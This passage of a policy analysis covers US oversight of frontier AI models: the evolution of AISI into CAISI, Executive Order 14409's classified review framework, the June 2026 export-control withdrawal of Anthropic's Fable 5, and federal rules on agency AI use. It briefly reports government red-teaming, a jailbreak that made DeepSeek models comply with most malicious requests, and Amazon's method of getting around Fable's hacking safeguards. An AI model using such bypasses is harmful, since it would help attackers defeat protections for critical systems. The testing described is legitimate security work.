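The compliance burden doesn't explain much either, since the rule would have taken at most 15 companies a few thousand hours a year and none of the leading developers opposed it in principle. The administration more likely objected to compulsory supervision of AI developers, especially under an order so closely associated with Biden. In 2026, when it wanted to examine new models before their release, it asked companies for voluntary access instead of reviving the reporting rule.

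## The AI Safety Institute and government testing of new models

Besides mandatory reporting, the government could learn about frontier models before their release through voluntary testing. Since late 2023, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models that developers choose to share. By May 2026 the office had agreements with five companies, up from two under Biden. In June, Trump ordered a separate system for reviewing the most capable models. The same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, whereas the Biden administration had never tried to block a model.

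### The institute under Biden

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, during an international AI summit in Britain. Its parent agency, NIST, develops measurements and technical standards and has almost no power over companies, so the institute depended on developers' cooperation. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said its job was to reduce the risks of AI models, with an emphasis on watermarks that would help people tell AI-generated content from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

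On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and work with it to measure and reduce the models' risks. The institute could suggest safety improvements, but the companies did not have to accept them or wait for its approval.

Late that year the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They measured how well the models could help with biological research, attack computer systems and write software. o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the older models. Officials could see from such results how fast a capability was improving, but no law or policy set a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

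The institute's security work grew in the administration's last months. Biden made it the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing in NSM-25, and told it to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. In November 2024, the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to study whether models could help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and conventional military operations. The taskforce included experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health.

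Even so, the institute as a whole had a safety rationale. The Commerce Department created it under ordinary powers not specific to defence and said its purpose was to make AI safe. Its supporters mostly argued for it on the same grounds. It therefore passes none of the three tests for a security rationale, although the task force would pass at least the test of stated purpose.

### From AISI to CAISI

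The institute had little political support in early 2025. Kelly stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic, according to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). None of the institute's staff went with the American delegation to the Paris AI summit in February. The same month, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recent hires, a serious threat to an office little more than a year old. In March, Wired reported that the institute had sent its outside research partners new terms that omitted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias".

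Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. He complained that earlier officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised to free innovators from those officials' standards. According to Nextgov, CAISI would still write guidelines, test models and make voluntary agreements with developers. It would concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all of which the old institute had also studied.

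CAISI's mission no longer included safety as a general aim, or the earlier emphasis on labelling synthetic content. Lutnick added two tasks that reflected the administration's concern with foreign competition: assessing rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden vulnerabilities, and representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

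The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The White House therefore supported testing about nine months before Mythos, the Anthropic model that led the administration to change its policy.

CAISI's best-known publication from this period is its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This was a familiar kind of safety testing, but the administration could also use the results to discourage customers from choosing Chinese models.

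### Five companies and more than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It does not divide the total between the two administrations, so it is weak evidence that testing sped up under Trump.

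Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. This lets testers see what a model can do if someone bypasses its safeguards, which matters more for security than how often the public version refuses harmful requests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use information about real weapons or vulnerabilities. The TRAINS Taskforce still brings in experts from other agencies.

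The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in revised form. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson calling the agreements "ongoing" and says they reflected updated memoranda of understanding, according to the spokesperson. CAISI had renegotiated its existing partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

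In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over at the end of the month.

Funding also stayed low. Goldman reports that a 2024 spending bill provided up to $10 million to establish the institute, and that in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, along with $55 million for NIST's wider AI research. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank close to Trump, considered CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. An office with that budget can test models only if developers give it access and substantial help.

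### One institution under two names?

The case for continuity is that the office is still part of NIST, still tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and still leads the same task force. Lutnick's description of CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government closely matches the role Biden gave AISI in NSM-25. Axios notes that people expected the office to shift from safety to acceleration, but that it kept testing.

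The argument against continuity is that the testing now has a different purpose. AISI's leaders wanted to make models safer in general, and they could also study whether models treated some groups of people unfairly. CAISI concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and foreign rivals. Its duty to oppose foreign regulation is also awkward for a testing body, because an honest report of a dangerous flaw in an American model could strengthen the case for regulating it. The renegotiated agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the companies' obligations changed.

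CAISI is the same institution as the AI Safety Institute, because it kept its partners and methods and added to them, but its mission is narrower. At the end of 2025 it counts as "kept but loosened", because it had dropped some of its safety work. By December 2026, "kept but tightened" is closer, because the testing covered more companies. The agreements of August 2024 were "replaced by a near equivalent".

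The parts of the AI Safety Institute's mission that survived were the easiest to justify on security grounds. But the institute itself was created for safety reasons, so its survival is evidence against the idea that only measures with a security rationale lasted.

### How Mythos changed the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI, a research group, later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

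The announcement worried officials who had not previously led AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared for the financial system, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Wiles helped reopen communications with Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models without restrictions, and the administration responded by labelling it a security risk.

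Within weeks the White House was discussing oversight it had recently opposed. Officials described early plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the end of April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without being able to block their release. The White House cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that future models should reach the public only after they had "been proven safe", and compared the process to drug approval.

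That comparison alarmed supporters of free markets. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued that an administration able to hold up a company's main source of revenue could extract concessions that had nothing to do with security, including limits on speech. It also warned that American policy could quickly come to resemble that of China, where the government can veto AI products. Trump declined to sign an early draft of the order. The version he later signed cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

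The new policy focused on hacking, and came when it did, because of Mythos. Personnel changes only made the shift easier. David Sacks, who had led the administration's campaign against AI regulation, had stepped back from daily work, and another senior adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. In it, he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers, then says that advanced AI brings new national security considerations. Section 2, on defending computer systems, includes an instruction to the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

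Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for reviewing models. It works in four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests of models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
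3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. Many reports described the period as a review before public release, which could come much later. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long such partners can have a model to themselves, so in theory a developer and the government could restrict a model to them indefinitely.

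Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. Just Security attributes this restraint to the fact that Trump cited no statute in the order, and courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory scheme without a statutory basis. However, the Defense Production Act was in force in June 2026, and Trump could have used it to demand information.

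The order also made CAISI less central to the work and does not mention it. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the review, while NIST is only consulted. CAISI had the government's most experienced testers of frontier models, but the order gave an intelligence agency the power to designate such models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

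On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Claude Mythos 5. Fable had extra safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

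#### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic dismissed the finding as minor. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it found were simple and could also be found by other public models. American and British officials had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a broad range of tasks. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, new releases would essentially stop.

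The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns, which a senior official described to Fox Business as "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Axios first reported other remarks by officials, repeated in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which suggest that they had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which they thought might take a few weeks.

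The technical dispute is hard to judge because the government published no evidence and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, which gives some support to officials who wanted more time. But pre-release testing had not produced an agreed standard. Government testers had examined the safeguards for weeks, and the company still could not know what would lead officials to block the model.

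The officials' reported reason is also a poor fit for an export control, because a hacker in the United States could misuse the model as easily as one abroad. Transformer concludes that the government wanted to stop the release for everyone and used export law because it was available. That seems right, since officials were trying to protect the government's own networks.

#### Is using a model an export?

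The letter notified a single company that it needed a licence. BIS had used the same legal tool for Nvidia's H20 chip. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with using it here. The regulation that the department cited covers military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The department also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, but that did not settle whether anything had been exported.

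Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Fable user, however, sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had said that potential access to technology alone did not count as a release.

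The government could reply that a foreign company might obtain some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do this with much effort, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the running version as an export of this kind. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently. The AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on weights would not have solved the problem, since users never receive the weights.

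Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the controls unlawfully restricted information. The controls ended a week later, so their legality remained unresolved.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to resume giving Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

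GovConWire reports that Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, the first of which was to expand access to its models before release and help officials evaluate them. The 2 June order had made such access voluntary, but Anthropic made this commitment while negotiating over a legal directive that had shut down its newest products, so it is hard to call the decision entirely voluntary.

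### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its own release during the dispute. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6, but offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this restriction, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news". The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that the company also said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

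The government issued no public order to OpenAI. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models, presumably with that in mind. The request also came before the framework in Executive Order 14409 existed, so the government was already influencing releases without an agreed procedure.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained or who had seen it. The order classified the tests and the threshold, but did not require the framework itself to be secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the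 administration was talking to many more companies than those three.

On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies. Public information about it comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the framework would limit employees' access to the models and require high-security storage and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Several agencies would share the review.

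The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it explicitly says that it does not restrict them once they are public. This is a large gap for a policy about hacking, since nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. It would be difficult to apply to Chinese developers, who have no reason to submit their models to the NSA.

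Secrecy also affected competition. Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and developers of open models had mostly missed the briefings, so the largest companies could plan around rules that their competitors had not seen. Semafor also reported that companies that know little about the framework may decide not to join it. On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

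The White House had still not published the framework by October, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal website Lawfare. The unanswered questions included which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

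### Has the government created a licensing system?

The administration says no, and it can point to section 3(c), the voluntary framework, and the short duration of both restrictions in June and July. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the aim was to strengthen national security and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a published list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass.

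Critics on the left mostly accept that the government needs some power over dangerous models, but object to how Trump has used it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order, the export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing, even if no single step does. It warns that a president could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party's organisation early access to a model before an election. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian agency, according to Nolan (2026).

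Many critics on the right reach the same diagnosis, though they trust regulation less. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's approach looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, told Axios that abruptly cutting foreigners off from the best American models undermined the administration's programme to promote AI exports. Some people in the industry wanted to return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

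Anthropic protested against the June directive, but in the same statement it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

The critics are right about the summer of 2026, when two leading developers needed the government's consent to offer their newest models widely and had no published standard to meet. Whether this became a lasting system is less certain. Only Anthropic is known to have faced a compulsory order, and because it had poor relations with the administration, its case may not show how officials would treat other companies. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" request now has to consider what happened to Fable.

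### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

Both presidents wanted to know what the most powerful models could do, but they used different methods:

| | Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amount of computing power used in training, or size of a computing cluster | Cyber capabilities above a threshold; the NSA director designates the model |
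| Legal force | Mandatory, under the DPA | Voluntary; cites no statute |
| What the government gets | Reports on training plans, security, model weights and red-team results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence over events, and models that copy themselves | Cyberattacks |
| Publicity | Thresholds and proposed rule published; companies' answers confidential | Tests and threshold classified; framework unpublished |
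| Lead agency | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the 2026 approach is a sounder basis for review because a benchmark can measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, and direct access reveals more than a company's own report. But unlike a classified test, Biden's computing threshold was open to public criticism, and developers could calculate before training whether a model would exceed it. The 2026 order also does not cover biological weapons or loss of human control, so CAISI's voluntary agreements remain the main way to test for those risks.

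CAISI's voluntary testing counts as having survived, since it began under Biden and continued through 2025. The White House again wants systematic information about the most capable models before their release, an aim it dropped when it revoked Biden's order. This is only a partial revival because it relies on voluntary access rather than mandatory reporting, so the reporting rule still counts as "never finished".

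The classified threshold, the NSA's designation power and the government's role in choosing early users are new. The use of export controls to withdraw a released model is also new. Biden's officials had planned to control exports of model weights, but their reporting rule would have let a company release its model the day after filing its answers.

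## Rules for the government's own use of AI

M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), set rules for the government's civilian uses of AI to protect people's rights and safety. NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, covered military and intelligence uses. OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with a memorandum that kept most of its safeguards. Trump left NSM-25 in force for more than 16 months, then revoked it on 5 June 2026, together with its list of forbidden uses. NSM-25 lasted longer, but more of M-24-10 survived, which is not what one would expect if a security rationale protected measures.

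### Two categories of risky AI

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) defined two kinds of AI use that needed special care. This memorandum, M-24-10, came from Shalanda Young, Biden's budget director, and applied to almost every federal agency.

AI counted as "rights-impacting" if it served as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation, and that decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to services such as healthcare and public housing. It counted as "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. Some systems, such as tools for medical diagnosis, fell into both categories.

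Young also listed 14 purposes that agencies had to presume affected safety and 14 they had to presume affected rights. The safety list included controlling dams and power grids, driving vehicles and protecting voting systems. The rights list included predicting crime, screening job applicants, detecting emotions and recommending who should have custody of a child. Only an agency's chief AI officer, a post that Executive Order 14110 had required, could decide that a listed use belonged in neither category. The officer had to base that decision on a written risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days.

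Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them, though OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. Before using a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. The agency could not use the system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Once a system was in use, the agency had to monitor it, review and retest it at least once a year, train the staff who operated it, and decide which actions needed extra human oversight. It also had to explain the system to the public in plain language.

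Rights-impacting systems needed further protections. Agencies had to check whether a system worked less well for some demographic groups, reduce any disparities that caused unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and consult the communities affected. They had to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them. Where practicable, they also had to offer a human review of the decision and let people opt out of AI and deal with a human instead.

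Suppose a benefits agency used a model to flag claims that looked fraudulent. Fraud detection was on the rights list, so the agency would have had to check whether the model wrongly flagged some groups, such as older claimants, more often than others. If it rejected a claim because of the model's output, it would have had to tell the claimant and explain how to appeal. It would not have had to offer an opt-out, because M-24-10 exempted fraud detection from that requirement.

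M-24-10 did not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies were exempt from its minimum practices. The memo meets none of the three tests of a security rationale, and civil rights groups were among its main supporters.

### What M-25-21 changed

OMB had until 24 March 2025 to revise M-24-10. Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April.

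*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". This category covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The core test is much the same as before, but the category is somewhat narrower. Environmental damage no longer counts unless it also affects something else the definition covers, such as human health.

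M-25-21 has a single list of 15 purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list leaves out voting systems, detecting emotions, copying a person's voice or likeness, monitoring students and child custody. Some of these uses could still meet the general definition of high-impact, which covers access to education, for example, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do. The presumption is also narrower for the purposes that remain. Under M-24-10 it applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, whereas under M-25-21 the AI has to be a principal basis for the decision.

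The required practices changed as follows:

| Practice | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Covers purpose, risks and quality of data | Also covers costs, and an official must sign to accept the risk | Kept |
| Testing before use | Required | Required | Kept |
| Independent review | By a responsible office outside the development team | By any reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system | Kept |
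| Human oversight and training | Required | Required | Kept |
| Appeals to a human | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate | Kept |
| Chief AI officers | Required | Required | Kept |
| Public inventories of AI uses | Annual | Annual | Kept |
| Waivers | Allowed if a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same test | Kept |
| Monitoring | Human review and new tests at least once a year | Periodic reviews on the agency's own schedule | Loosened |
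| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer approves | Loosened |
| Deciding that a listed use is not risky | Only the chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | Loosened |
| Public consultation | Agencies must consult affected communities | Agencies must let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Loosened |
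| Discrimination checks | Agencies must compare results across groups and reduce harmful disparities | No required comparison | Dropped |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |

M-25-21 still addresses discrimination in part. Impact assessments must describe any data about legally protected groups and any plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor their systems for possible violations of civil rights law. But a model can treat one group worse than another without using any data about that group, for instance by using postcodes that correlate with race. M-24-10 directed agencies to look for such proxies and measure the results. Under M-25-21, an agency that never compares groups might not discover the problem.

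The loss of individual notice also weakens the right to appeal. A claimant flagged by the benefits agency's model can still ask for a human review, and may well receive an ordinary rejection letter. But the claimant may not know that a model was involved, and so may not think to question whether it made a mistake. A coalition led by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025) had asked OMB in March to keep both the inventories and the notices to people harmed by a decision, but OMB kept only the inventories.

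The rules on waivers changed less than two published comparisons suggest. The Biden and Trump memoranda set out the standard for waivers in the same words, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the new standard as more permissive. Biden's memorandum, M-24-10, already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) treats public disclosure as new.

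The bigger change concerns systems that agencies decide are not high-impact. To get a waiver, an agency has to acknowledge that its system is high-impact, and its chief AI officer has to justify each exception. But if an official decides that a listed use is not high-impact, none of the minimum practices apply, and under M-25-21 that official could be the person running the project. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision, and the agency still has to publish a summary of it, but OMB sees the documentation only if it asks.

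### Continuity or retreat?

Brookings argues that the Trump administration reinforced the system it inherited. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and governance boards, and the council where those officers meet also remains. The most dangerous systems still need testing, impact assessments and human oversight. Brookings traces these ideas to a 2020 executive order from Trump's first term, which set principles for trustworthy AI in government and required agencies to list their uses of AI.

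Legislation partly explains the continuity. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, and requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. A 2022 law requires the inventories. OMB could therefore rewrite M-24-10, but could not withdraw it without replacing it. However, Congress did not write most of the detailed safeguards, so it was OMB's choice to keep testing and appeals and to drop opt-outs.

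OMB replaced its memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, with M-25-22 on the same day that it replaced M-24-10. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a long-awaited contract clause on AI, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, bases much of her criticism on the purchasing rules. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, Goodman (2025) objects that M-25-22 removed the earlier requirement to follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks, along with any discussion of equity or bias. In her view, Biden's officials wanted to use the government's buying power to make AI more trustworthy across the whole market, while Trump's officials mainly wanted to buy faster and more cheaply. Her argument is less persuasive when applied to M-25-21, which kept a substantial list of safeguards.

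Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, take a middle position. They call Biden's approach "governance-led adoption" and Trump's "adoption-led governance", meaning that risk management survived but now mainly supports faster AI adoption. They expect lawyers and oversight officials to have less power to slow projects.

Some of the study's evidence comes from the council of chief AI officers. The study found that 89% of the members under Trump had come from government jobs, compared with 19% under Biden, and concludes that the council had moved from generating ideas to putting AI into operation. This comparison is weak because the council had only nine members under Trump, and the study classified them by their current jobs but Biden's 17 members by the jobs they had held before joining. The memoranda support the argument better. Vought told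 agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risks.

Brookings is right about the institutions and most of the procedures, but the changes were uneven, as the critics say. Most of the safeguards OMB kept help an agency find out whether its own system works, while most of those it dropped helped the people affected by the agency's decisions.

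### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices. M-24-10's deadline had passed in December 2024, so the new memorandum gave agencies another 16 months. An agency that missed the new deadline had to stop using the AI system in question, but the memorandum set no other penalty.

The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had prepared for the deadline and reported widely varying results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had one of the largest tasks because it was using 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It published information on the required practices for all 90. It also retired four other systems or moved them back to an earlier stage of development,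 which exempted them. The Labor Department reported full compliance, but it had identified only one high-impact system, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

Other agencies had gaps in their published records. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished and that work on monitoring was still under way. The State Department had two high-impact systems left after retiring a third, and listed no established appeal process for either.

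Some agencies changed their classifications instead. The Energy Department had listed two systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, but later decided they were not. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These may have been sensible corrections, since office software is seldom used to decide anyone's rights. But an approaching deadline also gave agencies a reason to reclassify systems, and outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was correct.

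Waivers were rare. The Energy Department used one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it did not consider the tool high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop. Several of them make decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Homeland Security officers, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and confirm their identities against a database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year. Without an inventory, the public can't check whether a department followed the required practices, although a missing inventory doesn't prove that the department ignored them.

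Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that agencies had been able to prepare since March 2024 because so many of the Biden-era practices had carried over. Trump's more flexible rules probably made uneven results more likely, but agencies had also struggled with stricter instructions. Langevin cites a 2023 study which found that agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier AI laws and orders required, and that nearly half had failed to publish an inventory.

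#### Pressure on the remaining safeguards

In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards for high-impact AI, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). M-25-21, however, explicitly lists pre-employment screening for federal jobs as presumptively high-impact. The two positions are compatible only if a person makes the real decision and the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. That is difficult to establish when a model has ranked the thousand applications a hiring manager sees.

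The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact systems in April. In September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classifications of high-impact uses and a board to oversee AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). At least some of the low numbers that agencies reported may therefore reflect poor classification more than low risk.

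Staff cuts also threaten human oversight, which both memoranda require. Will (2026) reported in October, in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. Meanwhile, agencies are using more AI. Denford and colleagues count 1,743 federal AI contracts in 2026, up from 961 in 2024. An agency with more systems and fewer people can formally meet the requirement by having someone approve each result, but that person may have only a few seconds to review it.

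M-24-10 counts as "replaced by a near equivalent" at both dates because M-25-21 puts the same kind of duty on the same agencies. At the end of 2025, agencies still had three months to comply, so the match was closer in the text than in their practice. The separate duties to check for discrimination, notify people and offer opt-outs count as "withdrawn".

### NSM-25 and its companion framework

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024. Its aims were to keep the United States ahead in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to build international agreement on how to govern AI.

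Much of the memorandum concerned competition with other countries. Biden told agencies to help skilled foreign researchers come to the United States, plan for the computing power AI would need, and make it easier for companies with little experience of government contracts to compete for them. He also told intelligence agencies to identify foreign attempts to steal from American AI developers and to warn those developers. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued on the day of the signing that the country could squander its lead if it adopted AI too slowly.

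NSM-25 also gave the AI Safety Institute a formal role in national security policy. Biden made the institute the developers' main contact for voluntary testing and asked it to examine whether models could assist with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and how far they could act on their own. It also had to write guidance to help developers manage these risks. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would run classified tests on cyber and nuclear threats, which required information that the institute's civilian staff could not normally see.

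A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set rules for the systems that M-24-10 left out. It banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech;
- infer someone's religion, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
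- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting government staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum;
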